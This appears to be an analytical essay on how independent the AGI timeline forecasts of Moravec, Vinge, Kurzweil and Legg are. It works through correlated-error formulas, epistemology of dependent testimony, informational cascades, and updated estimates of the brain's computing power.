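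Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but stood by the conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive, for reasons that don't depend on the faulty comparison. He pointed out that their predictions disagree widely and that many have already failed. Research on expertise also suggests that people develop good judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts AGI may wait decades to find out.

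The best argument against the generational explanation is that most of the four kept their dates. If Kurzweil had only been following the habit, he would now be predicting AGI for the 2050s, but he still says 2029, which is three years away. Legg's date has gone from 26 years away to two. Vinge did not change his range when he reviewed it in 2003. Moravec may be an exception. He wrote in 1998 that humanlike performance was still forty years away, as it had been ten years earlier, although the dates he published in 1988 were for hardware.

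Forecasters as a group have not followed the rule strictly either. Alexander reports Matthew Barnett's calculation that the median forecast was 25 years ahead, excluding dates beyond 2100. But Alexander found it unclear whether the average predicted date had moved a year later every year since 1980. More recently, half of the forecasters in a survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

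If an author keeps the same date over the years, he isn't choosing a new one by habit each time, but that doesn't show much about how he chose the first. Kurzweil could have picked 2029 in 1999 because thirty years felt right, then defended it to stay consistent. A habit of guessing thirty years could also produce a correct date by chance. If AGI arrives around 2029, the guess was right in 1999 but would have been wrong in the 1960s, and no one could have used the habit to tell the difference.

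### Who was asked?

A forecaster can also find agreement by asking people who are likely to agree. When Carl Shulman questioned Legg's 90% range in the comments on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg granted that he had quite likely done this. The people he had asked followed theoretical neuroscience, wanted to use it for AGI and thought about the exponential growth of computing. The first trait is mainly a matter of knowledge, but people who already expect AGI fairly soon are more likely to have the other two.

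Shulman then offered a counterexample in Josh Tenenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience and disagreed very strongly with the estimates, especially the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. But he recalled that Tenenbaum approached the subject through cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to help much with AGI. When Shulman asked how much cognitive science he had read, Legg said not a lot. The papers people had sent him had seemed speculative, "almost like philosophy rather than science", and he thought the solid results were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

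The same kind of selection affects the published record as a whole. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compares groups in the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median researcher in the rest of AI. Optimists may be more likely to go into AGI research, or AGI researchers may know something that others don't. AI Impacts therefore treats the gap as a rough upper limit on the bias from selection. If selection explained all of the gap, correcting Legg's 2028 would give about 2048, and if it explained half, about 2038.

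People who expect AI early are also more likely to say so in public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and a collector will record their dates. The others will have no reason to bring it up. Similarly, the collection included Kurzweil's prediction, from his bet with Mitch Kapor, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, but had no entry for Kapor, who bet that none would. By comparing public statements with surveys, AI Impacts estimated that such biases make the median date less than a decade too early.

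Legg described another gap in the record, and the missing dates could either strengthen or weaken the apparent agreement. He told a commenter that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet and left AGI out of their papers for fear that other academics would call them cranks. Some of them may have expected AGI as early as he did, or earlier, without publishing a date.

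Legg's best defence is that he had a reason for preferring some experts to others, and events have largely supported it. He said he trusted machine learning before anyone knew how it would turn out, and the large language models of the 2020s came out of that field. It is sensible to choose experts whose knowledge bears on the question. But choosing the right field does not make the date right, and Legg gave no reason why a machine learning specialist should be able to date AGI to within eighteen years. He also learned Tenenbaum's answer before explaining why it should count for less. His colleagues' agreement would have been better evidence if he had decided whom to trust before hearing their answers.

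## How much does a second forecast add when it shares a source with the first?

A second forecast that shares a source with the first usually adds something, but less than a forecast made from scratch. Statisticians have a formula for how much it adds, which depends on how likely the two forecasters are to be wrong together. Philosophers have argued over the related problem of how to tell whether the second person would have noticed if the first had been wrong.

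### The effective number of forecasts

Suppose several people each estimate the year of some event. They are equally good at it, so each person's error averages zero over many such questions and has the same variance, σ², which is the average of the squared error. Any two people's errors have the same correlation, ρ. If we average n of these estimates, then:

variance of the average's error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

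If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks to σ² ÷ n. So m forecasts with unrelated errors have a variance of σ² ÷ m. To find how many of them would carry as much information as the n correlated forecasts, we set the two variances equal and solve for m:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on what such a set can tell us tend to be "remarkably low." *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the same correction to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples.

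| Error correlation (ρ) | 2 forecasts | 4 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Limit (1 ÷ ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.6 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To see why there is a limit, we can split the variance into two parts:

variance of the average's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ n

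The right-hand part comes from mistakes that each forecaster makes alone, and these average out as n grows. The left-hand part comes from mistakes they share. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes it as constant, however many experts we add. With enough forecasts only ρσ² remains, which is the variance we would get from averaging 1 ÷ ρ forecasts with unrelated errors.

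Suppose each forecast is typically off by ten years. If the errors are unrelated, the average of ten forecasts is typically off by about three years. If the correlation ρ between errors is 0.5, the average is typically off by more than seven years, and adding another thousand forecasts would barely improve it.

The limit is the same when experts give probabilities instead of dates, according to *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012). For plain yes-or-no answers, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated fourteen advisers who were each right 70% of the time. With unrelated errors, all fourteen would be wrong together about once in twenty million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 this happened about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5 about once in 66. (The correlation here is between hidden scores that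 determine whether each adviser is right, so it isn't quite the ρ in the table.)

Under the same model with a correlation of 0.5, all fourteen advisers are right together about a fifth of the time, and a unanimous answer is wrong about one time in fourteen. If three advisers with unrelated errors all agreed, they would be wrong about as often.

Real experts' judgments can be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and up to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In another of their examples, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year, and the average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Under the formula, those thirteen forecasts would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

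But the *Time* correlation is between forecasts, and the formula requires the correlation between errors. Good forecasters tend to agree because they are often right. Zach Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* (2019) that two people who each answer five sixths of the same yes-or-no questions correctly must agree on at least two thirds of them, even if they have nothing else in common. The errors of the thirteen may therefore have been less correlated than their forecasts.

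Broomell and Budescu also modelled how experts' opinions become correlated. Each expert in their model weighs a set of clues, and the correlation between the clues is especially important. If two experts each rely on a single, different clue and use it without error, their opinions are exactly as correlated as the two clues. Looking at different evidence therefore helps less if all the evidence has a common origin.

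The formula can mislead if the forecasters aren't equally good. Suppose one forecaster copies another's date with a random error added. If the original is typically 6 years out and the added error is typically 4.5 years, the copy is typically 7.5 years out, and the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is 0.8. The formula gives a value of 1.11 forecasts for the pair, but the pair is worth exactly one forecast, because the copy adds only noise to the original.

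The effective number of forecasts can also mislead if the forecasters have already learned from one another. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models experts who see some of their colleagues' forecasts before giving their own. If two people with unrelated errors exchange estimates and each reports the average, their reports are identical. The effective number is then one, but that one report is as good as two of the original estimates.

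### Would the second person have noticed a mistake?

People who forecast a single distant event seldom have a track record from which we could measure ρ, but we can still ask how the second person came to agree with the first. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but the agreement of even a thousand followers gives an outsider no further reason to believe him. Goldman thought the same of people who uncritically repeat a rumour.

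Goldman stated the point with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. If X believes the claim and Y agrees, the ratio for the two of them is:

[P(X believes it | true) ÷ P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y agrees with X | true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X | false)]

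The bar means "given that the claim is". The left-hand bracket is what we learn from X alone, and the right-hand bracket is what Y adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the right-hand bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector." Even someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time adds nothing if their reasons for agreeing are unrelated to the truth.

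Suppose a bridge is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Ann, an engineer, inspects it. She would call it unsafe 80% of the time if it were unsafe and 20% of the time if it were safe. Her ratio is 4, so when she calls it unsafe, the probability that it is unsafe rises from 50% to 80%. Her colleague Ben then agrees with her.

| How Ben reaches his view | Agrees if Ann is right | Agrees if Ann is wrong | Ben's ratio | Probability that the bridge is unsafe |
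|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats her conclusion nine times out of ten | 90% | 90% | 1 | 80% |
| Checks her report and catches half of her mistakes | 100% | 50% | 2 | 89% |
| Inspects the bridge himself, as accurately as she did | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

Ben can add evidence without starting from scratch. Goldman allowed that one person might listen to another's reasons, consider objections the other had missed, and agree because those objections fail. He concluded that a small group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another. His example was that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

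David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), objected to the principle that believers who aren't independent add nothing. He argued that it is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples are unconvincing. He thought this also affected how we should treat rumours. Rumours are indeed a doubtful example of the principle, because people who pass one on could often have disbelieved it. If a neighbour who knows a family well repeats a story about them, the story has at least passed a check against knowledge that a stranger lacks.

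Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, concluding that we don't need a principle about dependence at all. According to Barnett's account, she distinguished people who parrot a source from people who rely on one autonomously, by assessing its reliability, watching for reasons to doubt it and comparing its claims with what they already believe. In an exam, one student might copy a neighbour's answer after checking it, while another might copy it without checking, but only after deciding that the neighbour is good at logic. Lackey's argument implies that either student's agreement gives us more reason to trust the answer. A parrot's agreement doesn't, but Lackey attributed this to the parrot's irrationality.

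Barnett replied with an example in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. If one of them says the chicken is male, we should be 90% confident. If all of them say so, we should still be 90% confident, because anyone using the method on that chicken would give the same answer. So we need a principle about dependence that covers more than who influenced whom.

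Barnett proposed that one opinion is completely dependent on another if, given the other, we could have been certain of it in advance. This definition handles the case of Lackey's second student, who copies his neighbour. If we don't know whether he trusts her, we learn from his copying that he does, which is some evidence that she is reliable. If we already know that he trusts her, his copying adds nothing.

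But an opinion can also be unpredictable and still worthless, as Barnett acknowledged. Suppose a student rolls a die to answer a yes-or-no question. He copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, when he gives the opposite answer. If she is right five sixths of the time, he is right 72% of the time, and nobody can predict his answer for certain. Yet once we know her answer, we learn from his only whether he rolled a six. Goldman's ratio gives the correct result here, since he agrees with her five times out of six whether she is right or wrong.

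Goldman therefore seems to be right about the arithmetic. In Lackey's cases, the second person's agreement adds support only because it was less likely if the first person was wrong or had been a poor source. Lackey is right that people seldom repeat a source entirely uncritically, so few endorsements add no support at all. But care alone doesn't make an endorsement valuable. Barnett described a student who double-checks every answer he copies but never changes one. His agreement adds nothing, because his checking never affects his answers.

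Dependence can also make agreement stronger evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben are each right five sixths of the time but have different weak spots and are never wrong about the same question. Whenever they agree, they must be right. In this example, also from Barnett, their errors are negatively correlated. By the formula, two forecasts with an error correlation ρ of −0.5 count as much as four independent ones.

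### What is left once we know the source?

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give the example of two friends, Alex and Jessie, who each tell you that there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow. They may have reached this conclusion separately, or they may have heard the same forecast on the radio.

Suppose Alex and Jessie both heard the same radio forecast, that the forecast is right 80% of the time, and that each friend remembers it correctly 90% of the time. Before you hear from either of them, a storm is as likely as not. When Alex says there will be a storm, the probability rises to 74%. When Jessie says the same, it rises to 79%. She knows nothing about the weather that Alex doesn't, but her report makes it more likely that he remembered the forecast correctly. The probability can't rise above 80%, however many more friends repeat the forecast.

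If you had heard the radio yourself, you would have gone to 80%, and neither friend's report would have changed your estimate. Statisticians would call the reports and the weather conditionally independent, given the forecast. *Argument Screens Off Authority* explains the same idea with a garden sprinkler that tends to run at night. Learning that it is night raises the probability that the pavement is slippery, but not if you already know whether the sprinkler is on.

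Jessie's report would still matter after you had heard the radio forecast if she had also checked a barometer and would have contradicted the forecast when the reading didn't match it. So once we know the common source, a further endorsement adds evidence only to the extent that the endorser could have found errors in that source. That extent depends on what the two people share.

The case of Alex and Jessie is an example of a copied conclusion. A copy is evidence of what the source said, and perhaps that the copier trusted it. It adds nothing for someone who can read the original and already knows its reputation.

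**Accepting an argument after examining it** guards against the mistakes that the examiner could have found. Suppose three quarters of Ann's mistakes about bridges come from a faulty gauge and a quarter from bad arithmetic. Ben reworks her arithmetic perfectly but trusts her readings, so he would still agree with three quarters of her mistakes. His ratio is 1.33, and the probability that the bridge is unsafe rises only from 80% to 84%. The examiner must also be able to reject a bad argument. Barnett suggests asking how likely a bad argument was to persuade the examiner, which may be very likely if the person who made it is charismatic.

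Two people who analyse the same measurements separately can catch each other's mistakes in analysis but not errors in the measurements. If the data contribute a variance of 9 to each person's error and the analysis contributes 3, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. Two such forecasts are worth 1.14 independent ones, and adding more can never raise the total above 1.33. A new set of measurements would help much more than another analyst. Pilditch and colleagues report that people in experiments tend to overlook how much of the evidence is redundant in cases like this.

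People can share **an unexamined assumption** without having read one another, as with the people who judge chickens by their strut. This kind of dependence is the hardest to find because there may be no citation to follow.

A shared assumption can also make further agreement count against a conclusion. Suppose every engineer relies on the same table of safe loads, which has an 80% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each engineer independently gives the right answer 90% of the time. If it isn't, they all call every bridge unsafe. As before, the bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

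| Engineers who all call the bridge unsafe | Probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 54% |

The second engineer's answer adds a little evidence, but if all ten agree, the agreement is suspicious. If the table were sound and the bridge unsafe, we would expect about three engineers in thirty to call it safe by mistake. If none did, the table is most likely wrong, in which case we learn nothing about this bridge from their answers.

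We usually can't tell what people share from how closely they agree. Pilditch and colleagues point out that shared evidence, conferring and similar training can all produce the same pattern of matching reports. They also show that Bayesian networks, the standard tool for such calculations, fail when people discuss things back and forth. Any figure for ρ is therefore an informed guess for a group of writers who have read one another for years, so it is sensible to try several values.

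### How can sensible people end up copying one another?

A crowd's choices can carry very little information even if nobody in it is lazy or gullible. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a queue of people who each decide whether to adopt something that has an even chance of being worthwhile. Each person has a private clue, which is right with probability p greater than one half, and can see what everyone ahead chose, but not their clues.

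The first person follows her clue. The second follows his own if it matches her choice and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both adopt, the third person should adopt too, even if her clue is unfavourable, because two adoptions outweigh it. Her choice then reveals nothing about her clue. The fourth person understands this, so he is in the same position as she was and also adopts, as does everyone after him. Bikhchandani and colleagues called this an informational cascade. Two initial rejections can equally start a cascade of rejections.

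If the people at the front disagree, the next person starts afresh. But cascades start quickly. Even when the clues are barely better than chance, the probability that none has started after ten people is less than 0.1%. The chance that a long queue settles on the right choice is:

p(p + 1) ÷ (2(1 − p + p²))

If each clue is right 70% of the time, a queue of a thousand people gets the right answer 75% of the time. Three people taking a majority vote, each relying only on their own clue, would be right 78% of the time. If all thousand had voted that way, they would almost certainly have been right.

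Once a cascade has started, everyone in it is a non-discriminating reflector in Goldman's sense, even though each has considered the evidence and chosen sensibly. Thoughtful people still copy, because deferring to those who chose earlier improves their own chances of being right. But their choices then don't reveal their private evidence to those who choose later.

Showing the evidence solves much of the problem. If people in the queue could see their predecessors' clues as well as their choices, a long enough run of contrary clues would change their own choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues also found that a small amount of new public information can reverse a cascade. A forecaster who publishes measurements and reasoning therefore helps later readers more than one who publishes only a date.

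The model fits dates less well than yes-or-no choices. A forecaster who can name any year can move a predecessor's date slightly towards what his own evidence suggests, and later readers can see the change. But if his evidence points two years later and he repeats a well-known date because the difference seems too small to argue about, his readers learn nothing from that evidence.

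## How many independent forecasts do the four dates amount to?

Together, the four forecasts probably carry about as much information about the date of human-level AI as one and a half independent ones. This estimate is rough, but the forecasters' writings show which parts of each forecast they borrowed, which narrows the range.

### What each author borrowed

A forecast of this kind has up to five parts: an estimate of the brain's computing power, the trend in the price of computing, the premise that hardware sets the pace of AI, the lag between hardware and intelligence, and any other grounds. In the table, D marks an entry documented in the author's own writings, and I marks one inferred from figures, dates or what the author leaves out.

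| Part | Moravec | Vinge | Kurzweil | Legg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-compute estimate | New, from the retina (D) | Borrowed from Moravec as a number of years to parity (D) | New in 1992, from a count of synapses (D) | Not used (D) |
| Price trend | New, from a list of 150 computers (D) | Borrowed from Moravec (D) | Recalculated from 49 machines (D), perhaps after reading Moravec (I) | Borrowed from Kurzweil, then recalculated for supercomputers (D) |
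| Hardware paces AI | New, from robot vision (D) | Probably borrowed from Moravec (I) | Source unknown, perhaps Moravec (I) | New version, built on scalable algorithms (D) |
| Lag | New, very short (D) | New, but with no number (D) | New, about nine years (D) | New, about six years after the main components exist (I) |
| Other grounds | Checks against chess and memory (D) | Enhanced people and networks (D) | Brain scanning (D) | Growth of data, neuroscience, machine learning (D) |

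Vinge borrowed the most. His main addition was the routes to superhuman intelligence that don't need a machine mind, but he wrote that three of his four routes depend "in large part" on better computer hardware. An error in the hardware trend would therefore affect every route except biological enhancement.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is not quite independent of Moravec's, because both men assumed that the brain has 100 trillion synapses. Moravec used that number in his 1998 paper to check the brain's speed against its memory. He allowed one byte per synapse, which makes 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so a machine with that much memory should run at about 100 million MIPS, the same figure he got from the retina. Kurzweil's 1992 calculation multiplied the 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations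 per second, so he disagreed with Moravec about how much computing the brain does with them.

It is also less clear than Legg made it sound in 2023 that he got the idea of the trend from Kurzweil. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he recalled people telling him in 1990 that supercomputers couldn't keep improving exponentially for another decade, and added, "told you so!" He apparently believed in the trend nine years before Kurzweil's book came out. Kurzweil may have persuaded him mainly that the trend would have large consequences.

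Readers disagree about whether Moravec predicted how long AI would take once the hardware was available. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the writer Gwern read the 1998 forecast as saying that serious research could begin only once cheap hardware existed, with no commitment to how long that research would take. Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed *Mind Children* and found predictions of a personal computer with human-equivalent power within forty years (2028) and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty (2038). On either reading, Moravec's late-2020s date is for hardware, so at most three of the four quoted dates are forecasts of intelligence.

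### Hardware and intelligence need separate counts

Only Moravec and Kurzweil worked out when hardware would match the brain. Vinge repeated Moravec's estimate, and Legg made his argument without one. The agreement on hardware therefore involves at most two forecasts.

Even two is generous. Suppose each man's estimate of the brain is typically wrong by a factor of 100, and that these errors are unrelated. At one doubling a year, such an error moves a date by 6.6 years. Suppose also that both men misjudged the doubling time in the same way, because both extended the fast growth of the late 1990s. If computing power really doubled every 18 months, Moravec's date would move by ten years and Kurzweil's by twelve. Taking eleven years as the typical size of this shared error gives:

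ρ = 11² ÷ (11² + 6.6²) = 0.74

Two forecasts with that correlation are worth about 1.15 independent ones. Separate estimates of the brain's computing power add so little because an error in the shared doubling time shifts the predicted dates more.

The hardware date still deserves more trust than the date for intelligence. In 1999 a sceptical reader could look up past prices, or write an edge detector and count its instructions, but nobody could check the lag between hardware and intelligence in this way.

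In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says the arrival of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how fast people learn about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power an AGI would need at any given level of that knowledge. Only the growth of computing power can be read off a graph. He argues that ignorance of any one of the three is enough to invalidate a predicted date.

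Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all extrapolated computing power and assumed that the necessary knowledge would arrive in time. Moravec and Kurzweil guessed different lags between hardware and intelligence, but neither supported his guess, so the second adds little to the first. Legg had separate reasons for expecting the algorithms, so the date for intelligence can count as somewhat more than the 1.15 independent forecasts behind the hardware date.

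### An illustration

The figures here are invented, to show how the count depends on what the forecasters share. Suppose all four dated the same event and each date has a typical error of ten years. Eight years of this come from mistakes they all make, such as expecting computers to improve too quickly or software to follow too easily. Six years come from each author's own choices, such as Kurzweil's lag or Vinge's extra routes. Unrelated errors combine as squares:

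8² + 6² = 10²

ρ = 8² ÷ 10² = 0.64

By the formula for correlated forecasts:

effective number = 4 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.64) = 1.37

typical error of the average = √(8² + 6² ÷ 4) = 8.5 years

Averaging the four dates would cut the typical error from ten years to eight and a half. Averaging four unrelated forecasts would cut it to five years. The next table varies the shared part of the error and keeps each forecast's typical error at ten years.

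| Error correlation (ρ) | Shared part (years) | Private part (years) | Effective number | Typical error of the average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 0.64 | 8 | 6 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 9.2 |

Some pairs of authors have more in common than others. If the forecasts are equally good, we need only the average of the six pairwise correlations to use the formula. One might guess 0.8 for Moravec and Vinge, 0.6 for Kurzweil with each of the other three, and 0.4 for Legg with Moravec and with Vinge. The average is 0.57, which makes the four dates worth about 1.5 independent forecasts.

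The spread of the dates gives some evidence about the private part of the error, because private errors make forecasters disagree. People tend to quote 2028 for Legg, 2029 for Kurzweil and 2030 for Vinge and Moravec. If the private part were six years, four dates would fall within two years of one another only about one time in 200. The close agreement probably comes from choosing which of each author's dates to quote.

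On comparable events, the central dates are about 2017 for Vinge, 2028 for Legg, 2029 for Kurzweil and 2040 for Moravec. (Vinge's may be earlier, since he also wrote in 1993 of seeing these events from twenty years away.) The standard deviation of those four dates is a little over nine years. If we use that as the private part of the error and leave the shared part at eight years, the effective number rises to 1.8, but the typical error of the average also rises, from 8.5 years to 9.3. The effective number measures the average's accuracy relative to that of a single forecast, so it can rise simply because each forecast has become less accurate.

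We can't estimate how much error the four forecasts share from the spread of their dates. An error that made all four dates fifteen years too early would leave the gaps between them unchanged.

### One forecast repeated, or partial confirmation?

Anyone who wants to count the four as one forecast can point to a chain of documents. Vinge cited Moravec, Kurzweil used Moravec's data in *Exponential Growth of Computing*, and Legg credits Kurzweil. The essays circulated too, since Moravec put a copy of Vinge's *Technological Singularity* on his own website, and a site of Kurzweil's writings carries another version as *What is the Singularity?*

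The four dates also share a premise, which Moravec (1998) stated in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*: "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." None of the four forecasters could test it on human-level AI. If it were badly wrong, Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates would both lose most of their support, and Vinge's and Legg's would be considerably weaker.

However, no document shows that Kurzweil's 1999 forecast depended on Moravec's work. He may well have read *Mind Children* by then, but he repeated the whole calculation with different inputs, so he at least had a chance to get a very different answer.

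People who extrapolated hardware got very different answers, several of which appear in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. In 1978 Moravec himself thought that cheap hardware equivalent to a brain was ten years away, and that thinking machines would begin to appear then if software kept pace. Waltz (in 1988) expected the hardware in 2017 and thought AI might take another twenty years. Eder (in 1993) arrived at 2035, partly from the growth of the human population. Yudkowsky calculated in 1996 that a singularity would occur in 2021, and Drum argued in 2013 for about 2040. Extrapolating hardware therefore didn't commit anyone to the late 2020s, which is a reason to keep ρ well below 1 and to be wary of a list that leaves these people out.

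AI Impacts describes Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts as based mostly on hardware, and Legg's as based on progress in neuroscience and AI and the work remaining in those fields. This supports counting Legg's forecast as partly independent, although it also depended on computers continuing to improve.

Legg could also have rejected the argument, as McCarthy rejected Moravec's premise, and he checked Kurzweil's claim about double exponential growth against his own figures. Because he tested some claims and doubted others, his agreement is more useful than that of a reader who accepted everything.

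But we hear from Legg partly because he accepted the argument. Suppose 10,000 technically trained people read Kurzweil's book. Even a bad argument that persuaded one in a hundred of them would produce a hundred believers, some of whom might well go into AI. If Legg had rejected the argument, he would have been less likely to end up in the job that makes people quote him. His agreement is therefore weaker evidence than that of an expert picked in advance.

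A correlation between 0.5 and 0.7 seems reasonable for the date of intelligence, which makes the four dates worth between 1.3 and 1.6 independent ones. A correlation of 0.2 would imply that the hardware premise contributed very little error, while 0.8 would be hard to reconcile with how much of the work Kurzweil and Legg did themselves.

### What others have said about independence

Of the four, Vinge came closest to claiming independence when he said in 2003 that people mostly reach the idea of the Singularity on their own, but he was not talking about dates.

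Yudkowsky comes closest to calling the dates derivative. In the subtitle of his dialogue, he calls timelines inspired by biology "The Trick That Never Works", and he begins with Moravec. But he objects that forecasters repeat a method that can't produce a date, which would hold even if they had never read one another.

Carl Shulman, in his reply to Yudkowsky's dialogue, defended the method, arguing that computing power should have "pride of place" in forecasts of AI because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour applied to AI has grown by only a few. If we knew that computing power drives most of the progress, relying on that premise would add little shared error, and we could use a lower ρ, though Shulman himself didn't call the forecasts independent.

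*Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021) uses the words "partly independent" to describe five lines of evidence, not Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg. The five are hardware growth, improvements in neural networks, expert surveys, models in which history accelerates towards a singularity, and an argument from our own place in time. In that last argument, the number of people qualified to think about AI doubles every five to ten years, so a randomly chosen one of them probably lives near the end of AI research.

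Calling the lines of evidence "partly" independent seems fair. Larger neural networks need more hardware, so the lines based on network size and hardware are likely to fail together, while the argument from our place in time uses no estimate of the brain. But Turchin was looking for the earliest plausible date, which he defined as the year by which the probability reaches 10%. The surveys he counted as agreeing with 2030 gave AGI only about a 10% chance by then, so they can't confirm Kurzweil's prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

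Later work can make the agreement look wider than it is, because some of it draws on the same forecasters. According to Coefficient Giving, which funds AI research, the forecasting work at AI Impacts builds on earlier work by Kurzweil, Moravec and several research groups. The essay *scaling hypothesis*, on Gwern's website, argues that simple networks become intelligent when they are large enough. It takes its dates from estimates by "pioneers like Hans Moravec", so adding it as a fifth forecast would count Moravec twice.

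## Have the assumptions behind the dates held up?

Computing kept getting cheaper, as all four forecasters expected, but more slowly than Moravec and Kurzweil assumed. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is still within the range that researchers find plausible, though that range is very wide. The premise that intelligence would soon follow cheap hardware is the most doubtful, because the forecasts were mostly about $1,000 computers, while companies train today's AI in huge data centres.

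### How much computing does a brain do?

Probably the most thorough estimate since Moravec's is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than thirty experts. He relied mainly on counting the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons:

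10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 operations per signal = 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second

The low end is based on one addition or multiplication per signal, while the high end allows for more complicated synapses. He got about the same range for the computing needed to determine when each neuron fires. He thought other cells and chemical signals probably added little.

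Carlsmith tried three other methods. The first, which Moravec had also used, scales up from parts of the brain whose work engineers can imitate. The second calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. The third, which he discussed only briefly, starts from how much information the parts of the brain send one another. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

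Moravec's 10^14 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 both fall within Carlsmith's main range. Kurzweil's estimate is therefore plausible, but not for the reason he gave. He assumed that every connection works 200 times a second, and Carlsmith doubted that the average was even 100. Carlsmith's range extends above Kurzweil's figure only because it allows for up to 100 operations per signal.

Moravec's estimate for the retina has held up less well. He counted only the detection of edges and movement, and neuroscientists have since catalogued several other functions: predicting where a moving object will be, signaling when an expected flash fails to appear, adapting to changes in light, and suppressing vision during rapid eye movements.

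Carlsmith compared Moravec's figure with two newer neural networks trained to predict the signals that individual retinal cells send down the optic nerve, one using cells from salamanders and the other using cells from primates. By his rough estimate, the two networks need about 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, while Moravec had allowed 1,000. Scaling the newer figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

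He treated this as only weak evidence that the brain needs more computing power than his main range, because the researchers had not looked for the smallest network that would work. He also pointed out that an object-recognition program can process ten much larger images a second with about 10^10 FLOP/s. That is half of what the salamander network would use to imitate 2,500 cells, and the program does a good deal that the retina can't.

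Carlsmith showed how easily this kind of counting can overestimate by applying it to a computer chip, Nvidia's V100. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per clock tick, or 2 × 10^19 a second. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the count would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computing in the same way, or underestimate it if much of that computing happens inside cells.

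Carlsmith's main method doesn't rely on robot vision, so it gives Moravec's figure some independent support. It doesn't help much with dates, because the range from 10^13 to 10^17 covers 13.3 doublings, which take more than twenty years at the current rate.

### What does $1,000 buy now?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that by the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. An operation on 16-bit numbers counts as sixteen bit-operations and one on 8-bit numbers as eight, so that chips using different number formats can be compared fairly.

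$1,000 × 1.4 × 10^12 ÷ 16 = about 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second

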